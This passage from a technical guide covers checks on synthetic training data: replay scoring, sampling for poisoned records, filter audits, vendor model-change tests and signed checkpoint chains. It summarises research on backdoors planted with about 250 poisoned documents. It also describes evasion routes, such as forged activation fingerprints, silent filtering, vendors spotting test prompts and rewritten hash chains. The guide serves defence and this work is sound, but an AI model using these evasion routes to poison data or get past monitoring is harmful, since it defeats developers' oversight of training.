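Results were weaker on mixed hardware. When the honest samples for Qwen3-30B-A3B came from both types of GPU, their scores varied so much that the higher temperature was hard to detect. Even with 10,000 tokens, the altered sample scored higher only 77% of the time. A few thousand tokens were enough when the checker and the generator used the same GPU type, number of GPUs and serving program. The team should therefore replay records on the hardware and software that the manifest names.

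The method of averaging also affects whether the test detects a bug. In another test, a simulated bug made the sampler ignore the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and choose at random between the top two. The ordinary average missed this on Qwen3-30B-A3B with mixed hardware, but an average of only the most extreme scores detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens. Computing several averages from the same scores takes almost no extra compute, so the team can use them all.

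The main experiments did not test a changed prompt or an added LoRA adapter, the changes that matter most in the running example. The closest evidence is a small study of five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B publicly. Three had higher scores than the rest, and two of those three used an older chat template with an older system prompt. Karvonen and colleagues think the older template and prompt probably explain much of the difference, but they did not separate this effect from other causes.

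Replay can probably detect a changed prompt, because the checker reads each record after the approved prompt, so the score rises wherever the two prompts lead to different tokens. But if the new prompt changes only the medical answers, an average over all subjects could hide the difference. The developer can measure this by generating some records with an edited prompt and others with an added adapter, then counting how many tokens the team needs to detect each change. The models in these experiments were also smaller than the example's 70-billion-parameter model, which is another reason to repeat the measurement.

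### Proof that the model sampled the text

Karvonen and colleagues also developed Activation-DiFR, which compares the model's activations. The generator saves a short fingerprint of its activations as it produces text, a few numbers per token. The checker runs the text through the approved model and compares the resulting fingerprints with the saved ones. This method needs far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR to detect altered output, because activations differ slightly even where the chosen tokens agree. Two tokens were enough to detect the 4-bit weights. On matching hardware, the fingerprints took up less than half a byte per token, or under 250 MB for the example's 500 million tokens.

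Activation fingerprints can't show who wrote a text, because the model produces activations for any text it reads. The employee could write 250 harmful records by hand, feed them through the approved model and save the fingerprints. The checker would then run the same text through the model and find a perfect match. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call such fingerprints proof of "reconstructability", not "generation authenticity". Token-DiFR would give many of her words high scores, because the model would have produced different words with the given seeds. The two methods work well together because fingerprints can detect altered weights and token scores can check that the model generated the words.

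Token-DiFR also leaves some freedom to choose the output. In the models that Rinberg and colleagues tested, rounding made more than one token acceptable at about 2% of positions, typically two tokens. A 500-token record has around ten such positions, which allows up to 2¹⁰, or roughly 1,000, acceptable versions. This is a rough upper limit, because a record that took the less likely token at every opportunity would look suspicious. Someone who controls the server could generate several versions and keep the one they prefer. Bit-identical generation removes this freedom.

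### How many records to replay

Suppose that the team recognises every altered record it replays. If a share p of the records is altered, a random sample of n contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This gives the following sample sizes:

| Altered records | Sample for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Chance with a sample of 299 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% |
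| 250 in a million | 11,982 | 7% |

The formula treats each draw as independent. A team that never draws the same record twice needs slightly fewer records. The exact formula for that case, which Chong and colleagues apply to segments of text, gives 11,910 records for the last row.

The last row matters because of the earlier finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the raw training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were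 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The million records in the running example are for post-training, so a second experiment by Souly and colleagues is a closer match. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same pattern. These were simple backdoors, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives realistic safety training afterwards. The results don't establish 250 as a fixed threshold, but they do mean that a developer can't assume a tiny share of bad records is harmless.

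It is practical to replay a sample of about 12,000 records, which contains 6 million tokens, or 1.2% of the production run. The team can draw 36 records from each of the 334 batches, which keeps the chance of finding at least one of 250 altered records at about 95%, whether they are spread over the whole dataset or all in one batch. This also provides 18,000 tokens per batch, enough to score each batch separately. Separate scores would help if somebody swapped the weights for a single job, because an average over the whole dataset would dilute the effect to almost nothing.

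Scoring each batch separately produces more false alarms. If batches from the tested generator exceed the limit 1% of the time, about three of the 334 in each dataset will fail on average. The team can set a stricter limit or draw a second sample from each failed batch before raising the alarm.

The team can safely assume that it recognises every altered record only if runs are bit-identical. Otherwise, if somebody changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a genuine record, the average score over 500 tokens barely moves, so the team would have to react to a single extreme score. Unaltered records also produce extreme scores. In tests with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, Rinberg and colleagues found that about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens received the most suspicious score possible. At that rate, 39% of unaltered 500-token records would contain at least one such token. If the team recognises only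 half of the altered records, it has to double the sample to about 24,000 records.

Replaying a few dozen records on matching hardware is therefore enough to reveal wholesale substitution, such as different weights, a compressed model or the wrong temperature. Catching small insertions requires checking every record. The batch receipts do this, as long as the serving software sends its output directly to the receipt service and not through the orchestration code.

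Receipts can't reveal a compromised server that alters 250 records before sending them on. For very sensitive data, the developer can replay all million records. Since reading is three to five times as fast as writing, this would take roughly a fifth to a third of the original run's computing time. Full replay makes sense only with bit-identical generation, because under the approximate method hundreds of thousands of unaltered records would contain a suspicious token.

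### Silent selection

Someone can also bias a dataset without altering a record. Suppose 10,000 of the questions are about painkillers, and the approved generator recommends a certain brand in 3,000 of its answers. If the employee can interfere with the filtering step, she can discard half of the other 7,000, which raises the brand's share from 30% to 46%. As with hand-picked seeds, every remaining record replays perfectly. The 3,500 missing records are 0.35% of the dataset, so their loss is hard to notice when the filters normally reject about 7%.

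To detect this, the team needs the records that did not reach the dataset. The generator has to log every candidate, including those that the filters rejected and those that the orchestration code replaced after a retry. The team then makes three checks:

- The log has an entry for every record number and every attempt, with no gaps.
- Each retry follows from the approved retry rule.
- The approved filters, run again on all the candidates, keep the same records.

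The filters have to run again on every candidate record, because a sample of the kept records doesn't show what was removed. This takes minutes for filters that count words or search for phrases. A filter that uses a language model takes more compute because the model has to process every candidate again, but no records have to be regenerated.

The employee might try to get around this by replacing an unwanted answer with nonsense before the filters see it. Even untampered filters would reject the nonsense, so rerunning them would give the same result. The team should therefore draw its replay sample from all candidates, including those the filters rejected, because the nonsense would fail the replay.

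If the filter's scores vary slightly between runs, some records close to the threshold will be accepted in one run and rejected in another. The team should check that these records are close to the threshold, and that about as many are newly accepted as newly rejected. It should also compare the content of the two groups. Rounding differences should not favor one brand of painkiller, so a one-sided pattern among the borderline cases is suspicious even if each case has an innocent explanation.

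### Responding to a failed replay

When a batch fails, the developer should quarantine it before looking for the cause. The training gate stops accepting its receipt, and any training job that has already loaded the data pauses. The developer should also quarantine batches from the same machine or the same hours until the team has replayed more of their records. Nobody should restart or update the servers involved, because the evidence may exist only in memory.

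The team then tests its own equipment by replaying a few records from the differential test, for which it knows the right result. If these fail too, the checking machine is probably at fault. If they pass, the pattern of mismatches suggests where to look:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly raised scores in all records from one server | Different GPU type or GPU batch size | Repeat the run under that server's logged conditions |
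| Raised scores in all records after a certain time | Software upgrade, compressed weights or changed settings | Replay with each version that was available then |
| Only about 80% of tokens match, in every record | Wrong seeds | Try the seeds of neighbouring record numbers |
| High scores on one subject only | Edited prompt, adapter or steering vector | Compare the stored prompts and replay more records on that subject |
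| Long stretches of high scores in a few records | Text that the model did not write | Trace who had access to those records |
| Records match, but the filters keep different ones | Changed filter or silent selection | Compare the content of the missing records |

Drift should be reproducible. If the team suspects an automatic upgrade, it can install the newer version and replay the failed records. If the output matches the records token for token, the team knows the newer version produced them. Until a replay matches, the explanation is a guess and the quarantine should continue. A match doesn't show whether the upgrade was an accident, so the team still has to find out who started it and whether anything else changed at the same time.

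The developer should not release the batch merely because the cause looks harmless, since no differential test has covered the generator version that produced it. Regenerating 3,000 records takes about 0.3% of the original run, so the simplest fix is usually to regenerate the batch with the approved generator and keep the old records as evidence.

If the failure is discovered after training, the developer has to find every model that used the data. The training gate's log lists the batches that each job loaded, and the receipts for processed data link the original batch to any shuffled or tokenised copies. The developer also has to find later versions of those models and any models trained on text they generated. If a model trained on batch 17 has since become a judge, the approvals that relied on it are also in doubt.

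Further training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, it weakened a backdoor only gradually, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. It is safer to return to the last version of the model saved before training on the batch, and train again without it. If the model is already in use, the quarantined records can at least help investigators look for a trigger. They can test unusual words and phrases from those records, a list of candidates they wouldn't have if they started from the model alone.

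## Generators behind a vendor's interface and generators that change during training

Replay requires a copy of the approved weights, but some generators have no fixed set of weights to approve. A developer who rents a model from a vendor never receives its weights, and when the model in training is also the generator, its weights change at every training step.

### What a vendor's model name promises

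Suppose a vendor hosts the 70-billion-parameter model in the running example. The developer can still hash the prompts, settings, filters and orchestration code. But for the model, the manifest can contain only the name the developer requests and whatever the vendor reports about its servers.

According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company doesn't change the weights or configuration behind a model ID, and an updated version gets a new ID. But a name without a date can be either a fixed version or an alias. The ID "claude-sonnet-4-6" identifies one fixed version, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the newest dated version of that model.

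The guarantee doesn't cover the software around the model, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. Anthropic warns that updates to this software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. Faults in the software can cause larger differences, as the company's routing mistake did in August 2025.

OpenAI also offers moving names, such as "chat-latest", for which OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update in August.

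Vendors eventually retire fixed versions. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, at least three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten these periods. After the shutdown, the developer can no longer run the old generator on new inputs, so the differential test of its replacement has to be finished before then.

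Some vendors return an identifier for the serving set-up with each answer. According to Microsoft's *reproducible output*, "system_fingerprint" represents the backend configuration. Customers can also set a seed, but Microsoft promises only its best effort to repeat an answer. Logging the fingerprint with every record takes almost no effort, and a new value is a good reason to run a test. An unchanged value is weaker evidence, because the customer can't check what the vendor reports. A new value doesn't always mean an update. In *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, an old post on OpenAI's forum, a user reports getting two fingerprints in four requests to the same model.

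### Model Equality Testing

A developer without the weights can still compare the vendor's current answers with those from the day of the differential test. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test of whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. The test needs only prompts and answers, and the second set can come from published weights or from the same vendor at an earlier date.

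The test uses a string kernel, a measure of similarity between two texts. This one takes two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. If P and Q are the two sets of answers, the distance between them is

D = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q.

For example, suppose two answers from the same set agree at 30% of positions on average, and two from different sets agree at 27%. Then D = 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.27 = 0.06. If the model hasn't changed, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the program repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recomputes D.

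Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each, limited to 50 tokens per answer. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Many vendors return only text, so customers must compare characters instead of tokens. This makes the test less sensitive, and it detected a swap between the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) for four Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

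Harmless formatting differences can also cause an alarm. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that the string kernel flagged one host of a Mistral model every time because the host left out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, it flagged the host 21% of the time.

### The Rank-based Uniformity Test

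Zhu and colleagues propose a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the vendor, but also a trusted copy of the model on the developer's own machines:

1. The developer sends the vendor 100 ordinary prompts, once each, and has the trusted copy answer every prompt 100 times.
2. For each token in an answer, the trusted copy computes the token's rank among all possible next tokens. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer full of unlikely words scores high.
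3. The program finds where the vendor's answer falls among the 100 trusted answers to the same prompt, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
4. If the models are the same, the 100 fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard statistical test checks whether they do.

A dishonest vendor might answer only some requests with a different model, so Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's detection rate over every share of altered requests from none to all. The average was 0.86 to 0.90 against hidden system prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, and 0.39 to 0.64 against 4-bit weights. Against 8-bit weights, it was about 0.05 for Gemma and Mistral models, no better than the test's false-alarm rate.

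The test can detect a changed temperature, but it may well fail to catch a vendor who adjusts the temperature to hide a swap, because it reduces each answer to a single number. If a substitute model chooses unlikely words too often, the vendor could lower its temperature until the scores look right. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try the test against an adversary who knows how it works.

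Because the test needs a trusted copy of the model, it applies only to open-weight models. It is also an odd choice for a data generator, since a developer who can run the trusted copy could write the records with that copy instead.

### Cheaper tests for frequent monitoring

Some vendors return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the chosen token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and compares the average log probabilities over several requests with earlier averages. In laboratory tests, this could detect a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly requests would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. But on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many vendors,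 only 23% of the endpoints that answered returned log probabilities. The method also had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No vendor confirmed a specific change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The figures may therefore include false alarms, and they don't distinguish new weights from new serving software.

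In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) introduce a method for detecting model changes without log probabilities. They look for border inputs, which are prompts whose two most likely next tokens are almost tied. At a temperature near zero, most prompts produce the same token every time, even after a small change in the weights. The token produced by a border input varies between requests, and even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie so that the same token appears every time. They prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes for ordinary prompts and grows without limit for exact ties.

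The researchers find border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that get different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial models they tested. Later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as those of earlier methods that use only output text. However, a vendor could recognise such strange prompts and answer them with the old model. The method is also so sensitive that a harmless software upgrade can trigger an alarm.

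If the generator writes records in which a model uses tools, *AgentProv* (2026) offers a more specialised comparison. It measures how often the model chooses each tool in a set of standard situations and compares those frequencies with earlier ones.

### Testing between approval and each batch

In the running example, the developer could add Model Equality Testing to the 334 generation jobs as follows:

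1. During the differential test, the harness collects ten answers to each of several thousand prompts that resemble production inputs, and stores them as the baseline.
2. Before each job, it sends 25 of these prompts, ten times each, mixed in with other requests. It uses different prompts for each test so that the vendor can't learn them.
3. It compares the new answers with the stored ones. If they match, the job runs.
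4. The batch stays in quarantine until the next test has passed as well, because the model could change during the job.
5. After an alarm, the harness repeats the test with ten times as many answers. If the difference remains, generation stops until the changed generator has passed a new differential test.

This requires 335 tests, including one after the last job. Each uses at most 12,500 output tokens, for a total of at most 4.2 million, or 0.8% of the production run. The baseline takes about another 4.2 million. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per test, about three tests would fail even if nothing changed. The larger repeat test can resolve those. One of the methods that use fewer resources can also run every few minutes during a job to give early warning.

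A pass means only that the test found no difference on these prompts. If the vendor uses a different model for a single job, only one or two tests can catch the change, and each may miss it. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests would alter only about two of the 250 answers. A backdoor that responds to a rare word would probably affect none of them. The vendor might also notice that a customer is asking the same question ten times and send those requests to the original model.

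The baseline may itself come from a compressed or tampered model if the vendor was already serving one during the differential test. Later tests can then confirm that the vendor still serves the same model, but not that it is the model the vendor advertises.

### Self-hosting, contracts and sealed data

A developer who runs an open-weight model on their own machines regains everything the vendor's interface takes away, including hashes, gates and replay, but has to pay for the hardware and may have to accept a less capable model. Renting the same open-weight model from a hosting company doesn't give the same protection, since most of the suspected changes in the monitoring study involved such models.

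A contract for fixed weights suits a developer who needs a particular closed model. OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, but doesn't specify whether the weights and serving software would stay the same. A useful contract would specify the hash of the weights and the version of the serving software, forbid changes without notice, and let an outside auditor check what the servers have loaded. Even then, the developer could miss a breach until after training, when compensation won't repair the model. Signed hardware attestations for every job would give the developer evidence in time to reject a batch.

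A developer with neither option can treat the records as text from an unknown source. The receipt service hashes each batch on arrival and marks the weights as unverified in the receipt. The developer then reviews the data itself. Word counts and number checks can cover all million records, a judge can score each one, and people can read a random sample. These checks should detect common faults but can miss rare bad records and hidden traits. Hidden traits are probably less dangerous if the vendor's model and the model in training have different base models.

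For records that will train a widely used model, self-hosting is the best choice if an open-weight model is good enough. Otherwise, the developer should seal the data, review it, and run the tests before and after each batch, regardless of the contract's terms.

### When the generator is the model in training

In reinforcement learning with AI feedback, the model being trained answers a set of prompts and a feedback model scores the answers. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, and the updated model writes the next answers. In repeated self-training, the model writes records, filters select the best, and the model trains on them before writing the next set. Because both methods change the generator's weights during training, a test of the current weights gives little information about the weights that will produce later records.

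Two people can still approve the process that changes the weights. Their approval should cover the hashes of:

- the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the model)
- the update code and its settings, such as the learning rate
- the prompts and the rule for choosing them
- the feedback model with its rubric, and any filters

The feedback model should stay fixed throughout the run. If the model in training scores its own answers, the standard changes as it trains, so it's safer to score them with a frozen copy. But a fixed feedback model that is corrupt would still pass every hash check and push each round of training in the same direction.

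Each later checkpoint has to include the optimiser's state as well as the weights. The optimiser is the part of the training software that calculates how far to move each weight. Adam, a common optimiser, stores two running averages per weight, which take 560 GB for 70 billion parameters at four bytes each. Somebody who altered these averages could influence the next updates without touching the weights. Hashing the weights and averages together, 700 GB in total, would take about a minute at the parallel speed given earlier.

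### A chain of three checkpoints

After each round, a service separate from the training job signs a record that links the new checkpoint to the previous one. The link for round n is

Lₙ = SHA-256(Lₙ₋₁, A, Cₙ₋₁, Dₙ, Cₙ).

Here A is the hash of the approved process, Cₙ₋₁ the checkpoint that the job loaded, Dₙ the root hash of the round's records and scores, and Cₙ the checkpoint that the job saved. L₀ is the hash of the signed approval. With invented hashes, a run of three rounds looks like this:

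| Round | Previous link | Checkpoint loaded | Records and scores | Checkpoint saved | New link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90ad… | 3fa1… | 18b4… | a96e… | 5c07… |
| 2 | 5c07… | a96e… | c3d8… | 47f0… | e12b… |
| 3 | e12b… | 47f0… | 6b92… | d85c… | 03fe… |

Suppose that after round 1 the employee replaces the saved checkpoint with a copy she has fine-tuned to recommend a certain brand. When round 2 starts, the loader computes the copy's hash, 2ee9…, which doesn't match the hash recorded for round 1, a96e…, so the gate blocks the job.

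If somebody has turned off the gate, round 2 runs from the substitute, and round 2's record shows 2ee9… as the loaded checkpoint. Anyone who reads the chain later can see the break between rounds 1 and 2. The checkpoints from rounds 2 and 3 descend from the substitute, so the developer has to discard them and continue from a96e…, the original checkpoint.

The employee could try to hide the break by changing a96e… to 2ee9… in the first record. That would invalidate the signature and change the link 5c07…, so it would no longer match the previous link recorded in round 2. If she also had the signing key, she could rewrite every record from round 1 onwards. To prevent this, the service should immediately send each new link to a log that another team controls.

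The chain doesn't show that the approved code produced each checkpoint. If the employee alters the weights in memory during round 2, before the job saves them, every hash in the chain will still match. An independent team can check for this by loading checkpoint a96e…, repeating the update on the stored records and comparing the result with 47f0…. This works only if the training software, like the serving software in exact replay, gives bit-identical results. Spot checks are much weaker here than for individual records. If somebody tampers with one round out of 100, repeating ten random rounds has a 10% chance of catching it, but the change can persist in every later checkpoint.

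In some reinforcement learning runs, the weights change every few minutes, and the generation servers may lag a few steps behind. Each batch receipt therefore has to identify the exact checkpoint that generated the batch. If the developer hashes the weights only every tenth step, records can be traced only to within ten steps.

### How small changes add up

An equality test is unsuitable for these checkpoints because training is supposed to change them. The log-probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 steps, even when the model had trained on computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. The developer therefore has to decide how much change to allow and on which measures.

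As with a series of small edits to a generator, a limit on each training round isn't enough because small changes can add up. The square root of Gao's distance D obeys the triangle inequality, so √D between the starting and latest checkpoints is at most the sum of the √D values between neighbouring checkpoints. Suppose √D between neighbours is 0.02, so D is 0.0004. If ten rounds all move the answers in the same direction, √D reaches 0.2 and D reaches 0.04, which is more than the 0.03 that Gao and colleagues measured between two entirely different models, Llama-3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. If each round moves the answers in an unrelated direction, D reaches only about 0.004.

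Fine-tuning steps can also add up in the weights. Chauvin and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model and found that its weights had moved about 270 times as far after 256 steps as after one. Steps of equal length in random directions would have moved them only 16 times as far. The steps clearly didn't cancel out, although the longer run may also have had larger steps, and distance between weights is a poor guide to behaviour.

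A slow shift in content can pass every test that compares each checkpoint only with the one before it. Suppose the feedback model slightly favours one brand of painkiller, and the brand's share of recommendations grows by a tenth each round, starting from 1%. With 3,000 painkiller questions per test, the first round raises the count from 30 to 33, while chance alone could cause a difference of about 15. After 30 rounds, the share is about 17%. The last round raises the count from about 476 to 523, which chance could also explain. A comparison with the starting checkpoint would show a rise from 30 to 523.

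Each differential test should therefore include the starting checkpoint, the last checkpoint that passed and the current one. If the developer splits the million records into 100 rounds of 10,000, each round takes 5 million tokens. Having all three checkpoints answer 3,000 new inputs takes another 4.5 million. Testing after every round would add 90% to the token count, which is too much, but testing after every tenth round adds only 9%. When a test fails, the developer returns to the last checkpoint that passed and loses up to ten rounds of work, so the interval between tests should depend on how much work the developer is willing to lose. The developer can also measure D and the refusal rate on a small set of inputs after each round, and run a full test early if either rises.

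The limits for total change should differ by measure. If training is meant to shorten answers, length can change a great deal, but medical recommendations and refusals of dangerous requests should stay close to the starting checkpoint's. When a measure reaches its limit, training should pause while people read the records that have changed most. They may decide that the change is an improvement and approve a higher limit, but every later test should still include the starting checkpoint.
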